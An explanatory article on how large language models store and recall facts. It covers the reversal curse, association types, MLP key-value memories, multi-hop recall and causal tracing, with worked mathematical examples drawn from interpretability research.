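# Factual recall in language models, the reversal curse, and whether models know facts

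## Facts, word associations and how a language model is built

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. They retrieve the information from their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers call this factual recall. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but failed to name him when asked who her son was.

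Both questions concern the same fact, which makes it awkward to say whether GPT-4 knew it. If GPT-4 did know it, its trouble with the question about the son is hard to understand. Otherwise, something other than knowledge produced the mother's name, and describing what did requires some understanding of how these models work.

### From text to prediction

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its one basic task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). For a text of just three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is

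$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \, P(b \mid a) \, P(c \mid a, b),$$

where the upright bar means "given".

During training, a program goes through a very large body of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Both processes run from left to right, so the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's.

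Almost all current language models are transformers, a design with a few repeating parts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5, so for those models the description is an assumption. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another by adding to it and reading from it. At token position $i$, layer $l$ performs

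$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ the contribution of the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron).

An attention head copies information between positions. It compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, but never with later ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the current stream. This is how the vector for "bank" can come to represent a riverbank in a sentence about water, mud and fish.

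An MLP layer works on one position at a time and looks at no others. It multiplies the incoming vector by a first weight matrix, suppresses the weak results, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues give the output as a sum,

$$m = \sum_u n_u \, w_u,$$

in which $n_u$ measures how strongly the input matches the $u$-th stored pattern and $w_u$ is the vector that the layer adds when it does. Many researchers accordingly read an MLP layer as a key-value memory: an input pattern (the key) calls up an output vector (the value). After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. None of this has dated. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still describes the standard model in these terms.

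*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealized case, the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there combines the two names into a representation of the basketball player, which triggers stored associations such as his sport and his team, the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries the result to the position of "plays", where the model can then predict "basketball". Real models are messier, but in this example the fact has to come from the weights, because the word "basketball" does not appear in the prompt.

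### Weights and context

A model can also answer from its context, which is the text it is currently processing. The context includes the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has generated so far. The weights, by contrast, store information from training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Models answer reversed questions much better when the fact is in the prompt than when it is only in the weights. Berglund and colleagues put invented statements in the prompts of four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, along with three worked examples. Each statement gave a name and a description in one order, and the question called for the other. Accuracy was 100% in every condition but one, where the smallest model scored 96.67%. The same family of models failed almost completely when the statements were only in the weights. So a general inability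 to infer "B is A" from "A is B" cannot explain the failure over Tom Cruise. When A and B are both in the context, an attention head can copy the answer. Otherwise, the model has to recall the answer from its weights, with only the question as a cue.

Many recent models generate intermediate text, called thinking, before the final answer, which somewhat blurs the distinction between facts in the weights and facts in the context. A model that writes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in its thinking has moved the fact from its weights to its context, where it can use the fact to answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding, which means having a fact in the weights at all, from recall, the ability to produce the fact when asked. It tests for encoding with thinking switched off, because a model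 that thinks might infer the answer from other facts.

### Writing a fact down

Most research in this area represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. In an example from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), the subject is the footballer Megan Rapinoe, the relation is "plays sport professionally" and the object is soccer. To test a model, the experimenter turns the subject and relation into a prompt and checks whether the model's continuation matches the object. The practice goes back at least to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences built partly from such triples.

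Reversing a triple requires the inverse relation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes the failure formally as a model handling $a\,R\,b$ but having difficulty with $b\,R^{-1}a$. For (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), the inverse of "mother" is "child". A person has one biological mother, but a mother may have several children, so a reverse question can have several correct answers even when the forward question has only one. Calderon and colleagues therefore discarded any fact for which one of their questions had more than one answer.

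The triple also slightly oversimplifies facts. Facts in ordinary prose often involve relations that no short label captures, and the same fact can be written as two triples, one starting with each item. Recall depends on the order in which the items appear in the training text. A forward question gives the item that came first and asks for the one that came after it, while a reverse question does the opposite.

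### Three things a correct answer could rest on

Suppose a model's training text contains the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", perhaps many times, and always with the country first. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented Andoria, along with other countries and cities, for *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, so that no model could have been trained on them before. After training, the model completes the sentence correctly. At least three different arrangements in its weights would explain that.

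A language model may have a string association, which is a link between particular word sequences. The extreme version is a giant table of inputs and outputs, like the imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, now called Blockhead. Milder versions are a practical concern. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a model's ability to reproduce its training text exactly from its ability to answer questions about that text, and the first does not guarantee the second.

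Or the model may have a directed association, a link from its representation of Andoria to its representation of Copperton. This link connects representations of things rather than words. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a well-known example of such a representation, a pattern inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern becomes active for pictures of the bridge and for different descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. A link that starts from a pattern like this should still work when the wording changes, because all the wordings activate the same pattern. But the link may run only one way. In the simplest case that Beckmann considers, the fact is a single weight that raises "basketball player" whenever "Michael Jordan" is active. Getting from the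 sport back to the man would take another weight.

The remaining possibility is a direction-neutral representation, a single stored item used to answer both forward and reverse questions. It would work like a database row, which someone who has either the country or the capital can find and use to look up the other.

| What the weights hold | Same wording: "The capital city of Andoria is…" | Reworded: "Which town do Andorians have as their capital?" | Reversed: "Copperton is the capital of which country?" |
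|---|---|---|---|
| String association | Correct | Wrong, unless the wording stays close to the original | Wrong |
| Directed association | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Direction-neutral representation | Correct | Correct | Correct |

These are pure cases. How much rewording a string association survives depends on how crude it is. A model that has learned only that "Copperton" tends to appear near "Andoria" and "capital" will still answer correctly after any rewording that keeps those words, but it will also make characteristic mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models sometimes name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names so often occur together. The bottom row assumes that recall succeeds. A model might store an item in a form that could serve both directions and still fail to recall it when asked the reverse question, so a wrong answer is weaker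 evidence about the weights than it seems.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a different paper from its near-namesake of 2019, drew up a similar list. A model might memorize statements so literally that small changes of wording defeat it, or memorize pairs of names while ignoring the relation between them, or form real abstractions of the things and relations involved. Direction is not among those distinctions, and it is where current definitions of a model's knowledge part ways. Meng and colleagues separate knowing a fact from saying words by rote, and their mark of knowing is consistency under rewording. By that standard a directed association would do. Calderon and colleagues ask for more. They put two forward and two reverse questions about each fact, in different phrasings, and count the fact as known only if the model gets every one of the four right more than half the time.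 A model with nothing but a directed association would fail. (Philosophers have their own and older disagreements about what knowledge requires.)

### Why familiar questions settle so little

For a fact about a famous person, all three arrangements can produce the same answers. The training text probably states the fact in dozens of ways, so a model could have a separate string association for each common phrasing and still look robust to rewording. If the text also states the fact in both orders, the model could hold two directed associations, one each way, and give the same answers as a model with a single direction-neutral item. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the size and variety of modern training sets hide many failures to reverse.

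Rewording a question only partly tests whether a model relies on word associations. Calderon and colleagues compared phrasings close to the source text with natural ones across 13 models and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. This is evidence against the most literal kind of string association. It doesn't rule out looser kinds, because facts from Wikipedia are likely to appear elsewhere in other words.

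Easy questions can badly mislead, as Zhang and colleagues showed by training existing models further on invented facts. They used one of two kinds of text. The plain text stated each fact outright, in ten different sentence patterns. The indirect text only implied each fact, for example by giving several cities a color each and then mentioning that the capital of a certain country had one of those colors. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, answered 100% of simple questions after the plain text and 95% after the indirect text. But its scores on reverse questions were 49.9% after the plain text and 92.5% after the indirect text. The corresponding scores were 53.1% and 98.8% on multiple-choice questions, and 36.2% and 81.2% on questions that required two facts in succession.

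They also compared the probability of the correct answer after a statement such as "The capital city of Andoria is" and after the same statement with "not" added. A model that has learned the fact should give very different probabilities. The models trained on plain text gave almost the same probability for both, as though only the presence of the right words mattered.

This is good evidence that a string association can be mistaken for something better, but the models do not fit neatly into one row of the table. Models that had learned only a string association should fail reverse questions, but these got half of them right. Zhang and colleagues think the plain text did teach some real association, only weakly. The indirect text is also not a clean test of direction, because the city comes before the country in the sample passage they print.

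Zhang and colleagues also tested which layers the models' answers depended on. They reset the weights to their values before the extra training, a few layers at a time, and checked when the answers broke down. After training on plain text, success on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. After training on indirect text, it depended on the lowest third. The two models had nearly perfect scores on the same questions but relied on different layers to answer them, and more simple questions would not have revealed this. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that we can infer little from the training task about how a model performs it, and that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist within a single model. If they are right, which of the three hypotheses is correct may vary from fact to fact, even within the same model.

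## How a model retrieves a fact

Resetting a few layers at a time shows which part of a model an answer depends on, but not what that part does. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the recall process in two older models with public weights, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights in 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion in 28 layers). They described recall as three successive steps, and later work has mostly added to or complicated their account.

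To complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model first uses its early MLP layers to add attributes of Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of the name. Information about the relation, ownership, then moves to the final position, the word "by". Finally, attention heads in the upper layers attend from that position to the last token of "Beats Music" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

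The enrichment happens at the last token of the name because no earlier position has access to the whole name. In this prompt, the name also comes before the question. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so the vector at "Music" is the same whether the next words are "is owned by" or "was founded in". The model therefore has to load many facts about the company and select the relevant one later.

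### The evidence for the three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined what a subject's vector contained by applying the matrix that normally converts the model's final vector into token scores. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, leaving out common words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token vectors before any layer had acted on them, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2. GPT-2's top tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Stark" and "armor".

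They then deleted the MLP or attention contributions of ten consecutive layers at that position. Deleting the early MLP contributions reduced the share of relevant tokens by about 88%, while deleting the attention contributions reduced it by less than 30%.

To study the other two steps, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier words, a few layers at a time. (Causal tracing, a related method, restores damaged states instead of blocking attention.) Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in lower layers, so the researchers concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

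The extraction step fits least well with the idea that MLP layers store facts and attention only fetches them. In 68.2% of GPT-2's correct answers, at least one attention layer extracted the answer, meaning that the answer was the top token in the layer's update to the final position. For MLP layers, the figure was 31.3%. The attention heads do select the right attribute, since it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector. But in 30.2% of the attention extractions, a head's own weights also linked the subject to the answer, so some facts seem to be stored in the attention weights.

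The whole account warrants caution. It covers only questions that the models answered correctly, and using the final matrix on intermediate vectors is an approximation, especially in early layers. The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but reports that recall depends more on attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

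### A lookup made of multiplication

The enrichment step requires an MLP layer to turn a name into facts about its bearer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already suggested how. They wrote the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V,$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, each row of $K$ is a key, each row of $V$ is the corresponding value, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. This is the key-value memory of the previous section in matrix form. The formula is still in use: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds only two constant vectors.

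A case with two facts shows that ordinary multiplication can do the work of a lookup. Let the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for France and its value $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for Paris. Let $k_2 = (0, 1)$ stand for Japan and $v_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$ for Tokyo. Leaving out $f$, which changes nothing here, we can fold keys and values into a single matrix by multiplying each value by its key and adding the results:

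$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both facts now share the same four numbers. Multiplying $W$ by either key still returns the right value:

$$W \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

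This works because the keys are perpendicular. The product $W k_1$ equals $v_1 (k_1 \cdot k_1) + v_2 (k_2 \cdot k_1)$, and the two dot products are 1 and 0, so the Tokyo term is zero. This multiplication retrieves a value from its key, though a different multiplication with the same matrix would go in the other direction.

In two dimensions, a third key can't be perpendicular to both of the others. Suppose a third country had the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. Before we store anything for it, $W$ already returns $0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 = (0, 1)$, a blend of Paris and Tokyo. Adding its capital to $W$ would also distort the answers for France and Japan. This interference is weaker in real models because their vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a very large number of directions are nearly perpendicular, and because $f$ removes some of the weak matches. It still limits how many facts a layer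 can hold.

The keys in a real model don't necessarily correspond to things like countries. Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a model with 16 layers and 4,096 keys in each layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 passages in the training text that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

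The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero. A single memory usually did not determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual memory.

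The formula describes what an MLP layer computes, but not what sort of association the layer holds. A key that responds to the word "substitutes", which belongs to a string association, has the same mathematical form as a key that responds to France under any description, which could support a directed association.

### Many weak contributions

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that fact retrieval in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, is less orderly than the three-step account suggests. That account suggests that the model uses the relation to pick out one attribute of the subject. The model's score for each possible next token is approximately the sum of contributions from all its attention heads and MLP layers, so they could calculate how much each head or layer raised or lowered the score of any given answer. They also split each head's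 contribution according to the words it came from.

For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attended to "Colosseum" and raised the scores of answers related to it, including Italy and Rome. Others attended to "country" and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, almost regardless of the subject. A third group of heads did both. MLP layers at the final position also raised the scores of countries in general. Italy scored highest because it was the only answer boosted by both the subject and the relation.

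Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a program that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The program could memorize the answers, or it could combine two tests, neither of which is enough alone. To combine them, it would add 1 point if the number is even, add 1 point if it is divisible by 3, subtract 1.5, and answer "yes" if the total is positive. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 both score −0.5.

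As a side effect, the heads that attend to the subject also promote irrelevant facts about it. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still substantially raises the score of "basketball", and the model answers correctly only because other contributions outweigh it. This explains why wrong but related words tend to rank just below the correct one, and it makes it slightly misleading to speak of a single mechanism behind an answer. Chughtai and colleagues used a small dataset written by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten, although it usually came first. They found similar mechanisms in a brief look at several other models.

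### An attempt to take the lookup apart

None of this explains how the early MLP layers get from a name to the facts. In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain this for one narrow kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the relevant part of a language model to five successive MLP layers. Given only the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, these layers identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

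A sum of two name vectors is hard to use for looking up facts about a person. A neuron (one of the key-value pairs in an MLP layer) might add a score for the first name to a score for the surname and fire if the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the four scores have the same total however we pair them. The model needs some way to respond to the combination of names and not just to each name separately.

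The team's experiments went against the simplest proposal, that individual neurons each detect a particular combination of names and directly output everything the model knows about that person. Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged performance, so later layers were building on the results of earlier ones. Different facts about Michael Jordan depended on mostly different neurons. In neurons that directly affected the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the combination of names arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

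Their second proposal had two stages. The first layers would scramble each name into an essentially random code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer had anything in common, and later layers would look up the code. The strict version of this proposal also failed. The team could partly read the sport from the early layers' output, with steadily better results from layer to layer, which would be impossible if those layers only scrambled the names. Early layers also responded more strongly to names the model knew than to unknown combinations. A looser version may still be true, since the layers did break up much of the simple additive structure of the names.

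The team did find one fairly recognizable component, a neuron that was usually more active for baseball players. Replacing its activity with an average value raised the model's error on those players from 0.167 to 0.284 on the standard training measure. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". The team thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. That may be because there is little in it to understand. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so a model has to memorize each case, and nothing in training makes it likely to do so in an orderly way.

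### Building a memory by hand

Another approach is to build a fact-storing layer from scratch and compare it with what training produces. Any such layer has a minimum size. If each of 1,000 subjects can have any one of 1,024 answers, there are $1024^{1000}$ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes $1000 \times \log_2 1024 = 10{,}000$ bits. In general, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of subjects times the logarithm of the number of answers. Several studies have found that trained models store facts at about this rate, although how they did so was unclear.

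Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, designed a layer that matches the minimum rate for some sets of vectors. The first part of the layer converts each key into a compressed code for its value, and a final matrix expands the code. The layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than earlier hand-built layers, and its size grew with the number of facts in the same way as trained layers. They count a fact as stored if the output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other, so the layer can tolerate a good deal of interference. They also found a trade-off between the number of facts in a layer and how well the surrounding transformer can use them.

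This design still treats the layer as a table of keys and values. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative in which the subject's vector contains the facts. In the simplest version, a person's vector is a row of blocks, one each for birthplace, occupation, native language and so on. The MLP layer receives the relation and lets through the matching block, but holds no facts about anyone.

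Ravfogel and colleagues proved that with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need a length proportional only to $R \log N$. Doubling the number of subjects therefore lengthens each vector by a fixed amount, and the MLP layer can be similarly small. Storing the facts in this different location still takes about the same number of weights overall, because every subject needs its own vector.

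They also trained small transformers on random facts, and this arrangement emerged without anyone designing it. In one experiment, they froze a trained MLP layer and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a different set of facts. The layer retrieved the new facts without further training, which a table of stored facts could not have done.

A large language model may not work this way. In the experiments, each subject was a single token with its own learned vector, but most names in ordinary text span several tokens, so the model has to assemble a vector for the whole name. The deletions by Geva, Bastings and colleagues suggest that early MLP layers do this. Their enriched vector, which carries many attributes until later layers select one, looks similar to what Ravfogel and colleagues describe. The table and the geometric picture may each correctly describe a different stage of the same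 process.

Either design supports only forward recall unless someone adds more. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) constructed an MLP layer that retrieves any part of a fact triple from the other two, including the subject from the relation and object. This shows that an MLP layer can support recall in both directions. But their layer has three separate entries for each subject-object pair, one for each part that might be missing. In the terms of the previous section, it holds two directed associations, one each way, rather than a direction-neutral representation.

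### What training attaches a fact to

We chose the keys in the worked example, but in a language model training determines them, and it can attach a fact to the wrong key. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

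The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. A larger model and more than a thousand passes through the text did not help. Accuracy was highest for dates of birth, which came immediately after the name in the text, but it was still only 33%.

To find out why, they fed biographies to the model and trained a simple classifier to predict each later fact from the model's internal vector at various points. Just after the person's name, the classifier could predict the employer hardly better than by guessing. Its accuracy jumped to nearly 100% only at the word directly before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "a person called Anya Forger, born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, worked at Meta", so it needed all the preceding text to retrieve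 the employer, and a question that supplied only the name was not enough.

Varied training text solved the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote five biographies of each person in different words, which raised accuracy to 41%. Putting the same sentences in five different orders instead raised it to 70%, and doing both raised it to 96.6%. The classifier could then predict all six facts almost perfectly immediately after the name. When other facts no longer reliably precede the employer, only the name predicts it, so training links the employer to the name.

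Including varied biographies for only some of the people also substantially improved the model's answers about the rest, even though it had seen only one text about each of them. The model seems to learn to store facts under names in general, which may partly explain why models trained on the internet can answer questions about obscure people.

The other remedy was to mix the questions into the original training. When the training data included one biography per person and questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test, because the model learned the answers to the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies.

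Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, looked into why mixing helps. (They are a different group from the Zhang, Li and Wu who invented Andoria.) They took existing models of about 3 to 4 billion weights and trained them further on 10,000 invented people, either with all the biographies first and the questions afterwards, or with both together. In Llama-3.2, a small Meta model, either method fixed at least 97% of the biographical facts in the weights. Accuracy on questions about people who had not featured in the training questions was 35.9% with two stages and 74.7% with mixed training. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues also broke the results down by type of fact:

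| Fact, in order of appearance in the biography | Biographies first, then questions | Biographies and questions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| City of birth | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

After two-stage training, accuracy fell steeply as facts came later in the biography, except for blood type, which has only a few possible values. We'd expect this if the model had attached each fact to all the text before it.

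They then compared the vector the model formed just before producing a fact in a biography with the one it formed when answering a question about that fact. Recall succeeded when the two were similar and usually failed when they were not. For people's jobs, the vectors were similar enough in 76% of cases after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. During mixed training, biographies and questions pushed the vectors in similar directions, so they ended up close together, while nothing in two-stage training kept them similar.

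A linear readout trained on the question vectors could still extract many facts from the two-stage model's biography vectors. This is good evidence that the model had encoded those facts and failed to recall them, although a readout shows only what information a vector contains. A more direct test would be to swap one vector for the other and see whether the model's answer changes. The switch from statements to questions does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Most of the mismatch vanished when Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues cut a biography down to the single sentence about the person's job, so it had come mostly from the many sentences before that one.

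These experiments show how a string association and a directed association differ inside the model. In a string association, the stored key is a stretch of text, so the model retrieves the fact only when that text appears. The key in a directed association is a representation of the person, which lets the model retrieve the fact from any question that names them. Which kind a model learns depends heavily on how varied its training text was, and a model that recites a biography perfectly may have learned either.

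### Using one fact to reach another

If recall produces a representation of a thing, and not just the next word, a model should be able to use the result to look up another fact. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found an internal pattern for Texas, a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, between the patterns for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the one through Texas.

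That intervention is strong evidence that a model can use one retrieved fact to retrieve another, but it doesn't show that this happens reliably. Ravfogel and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments, say that language models struggle with questions that require several facts in a row. When models succeed, they sometimes work through the intermediate answer and sometimes go directly from question to answer without representing it. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, found that models sometimes fail to recall a fact they need for a reasoning question and take a shortcut instead. Strengthening the recall of that fact inside the model improved its reasoning.

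A model that reliably recalls single facts may still fail to combine them. In the Andoria experiments, the model trained on plain statements answered simple questions perfectly but failed most two-step ones.

Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the layers. A model that answers immediately passes each token through its layers once, so after it retrieves Texas, it has only the later layers left to get from Texas to Austin. One of those layers must hold facts about state capitals, even if an earlier layer already does. The model may therefore be able to retrieve a fact as the first step but not as the second.

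Ravfogel and colleagues worked out what a model needs in order to answer every possible chain of $k$ relations without error in a simplified setting. It can have $k$ layers with a full table of facts in each, or it can store the answers to all the chains in the subject's vector in advance. The second option needs a vector whose length is proportional to $R^k \log N$. With $R = 10$ relations, there are 100 chains of two steps and 1,000 of three. They proved that no design can do much better. A real model can use fewer layers or shorter vectors, but only by failing on some chains.

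Writing out the intermediate steps removes most of this difficulty. If the model first writes "Texas", the word enters the context and passes through all the layers, including the ones that hold state capitals. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a single layer is then enough for chains of any length, with vectors only slightly longer than those needed for one fact.

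## How researchers locate a stored fact

The best-known method for finding where a network stores a particular fact is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They corrupted a model's input, then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer.

### Three runs of one prompt

In causal tracing, researchers run the same prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its residual stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise obscures the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls. The restored run starts from the same noisy input, but at one token and layer the researchers replace the corrupted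 state with the clean one. The model then computes the rest without further intervention.

Two differences summarize the result for an answer $o$. The total effect is the harm done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it one restored state undoes:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

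Suppose (with invented numbers) that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at "Needle" in layer 15 raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. Restoring the state at "downtown" in the same layer raises it only to 0.12, an effect of 0.02. The researchers repeat this for every token and layer to map which states affect the answer to this prompt.

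They then average the maps over many facts. Suppose a second fact has a clean probability of 0.30, a corrupted probability of 0.05 and a restored probability of 0.10 at the last token of its subject in layer 15. Its indirect effect there is 0.05. Averaging this with the first fact's 0.30 gives 0.175, which isn't close to either fact's effect. Some researchers first divide each indirect effect by that fact's total effect, which gives 60% and 20% here and an average of 40%. This makes it easier to compare models that differ in confidence.

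### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, could complete correctly. Adding noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

Two sites stood out. The late site, in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, was expected because the model produces its answer from there. The new finding was an early site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Its effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

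The researchers also restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's contribution made almost no difference, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the final token, attention mattered more.

A restored state that brings back "Seattle" might only identify the Space Needle, with later layers looking up the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states as before but held the MLP contributions at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer still brought back the answer. They found no such contrast when they froze attention instead. This suggests that the early states depended on the middle MLP layers to supply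 the answer, and that the states in higher layers already contained it.

From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and add them up, and that attention later copies the result to the final token. This agrees well with the three-step account in the previous section. They also conjectured that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers.

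### Other kinds of model

Meng and colleagues found similar sites in models other than GPT-2 XL, ranging from 334 million to 20 billion weights, although the peak layers differed. In GPT-J, attention in the first layers also had a noticeable effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) attributes this effect to the model combining the tokens of a name, because a follow-up test suggested that attention contributed little to the recall itself.

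All these models generate text from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, attending to the text on both sides. They compared LLaDA with Llama 3, and Dream with Qwen2.5, whose weights Dream started from. All four models had an early MLP site at the subject's last token and a late attention site where the answer goes. The peaks at the early site were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair gave with similar confidence.

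The match is slightly surprising because LLaDA was trained from scratch and, with access to the whole name at every token, has no obvious need to wait for the last one.

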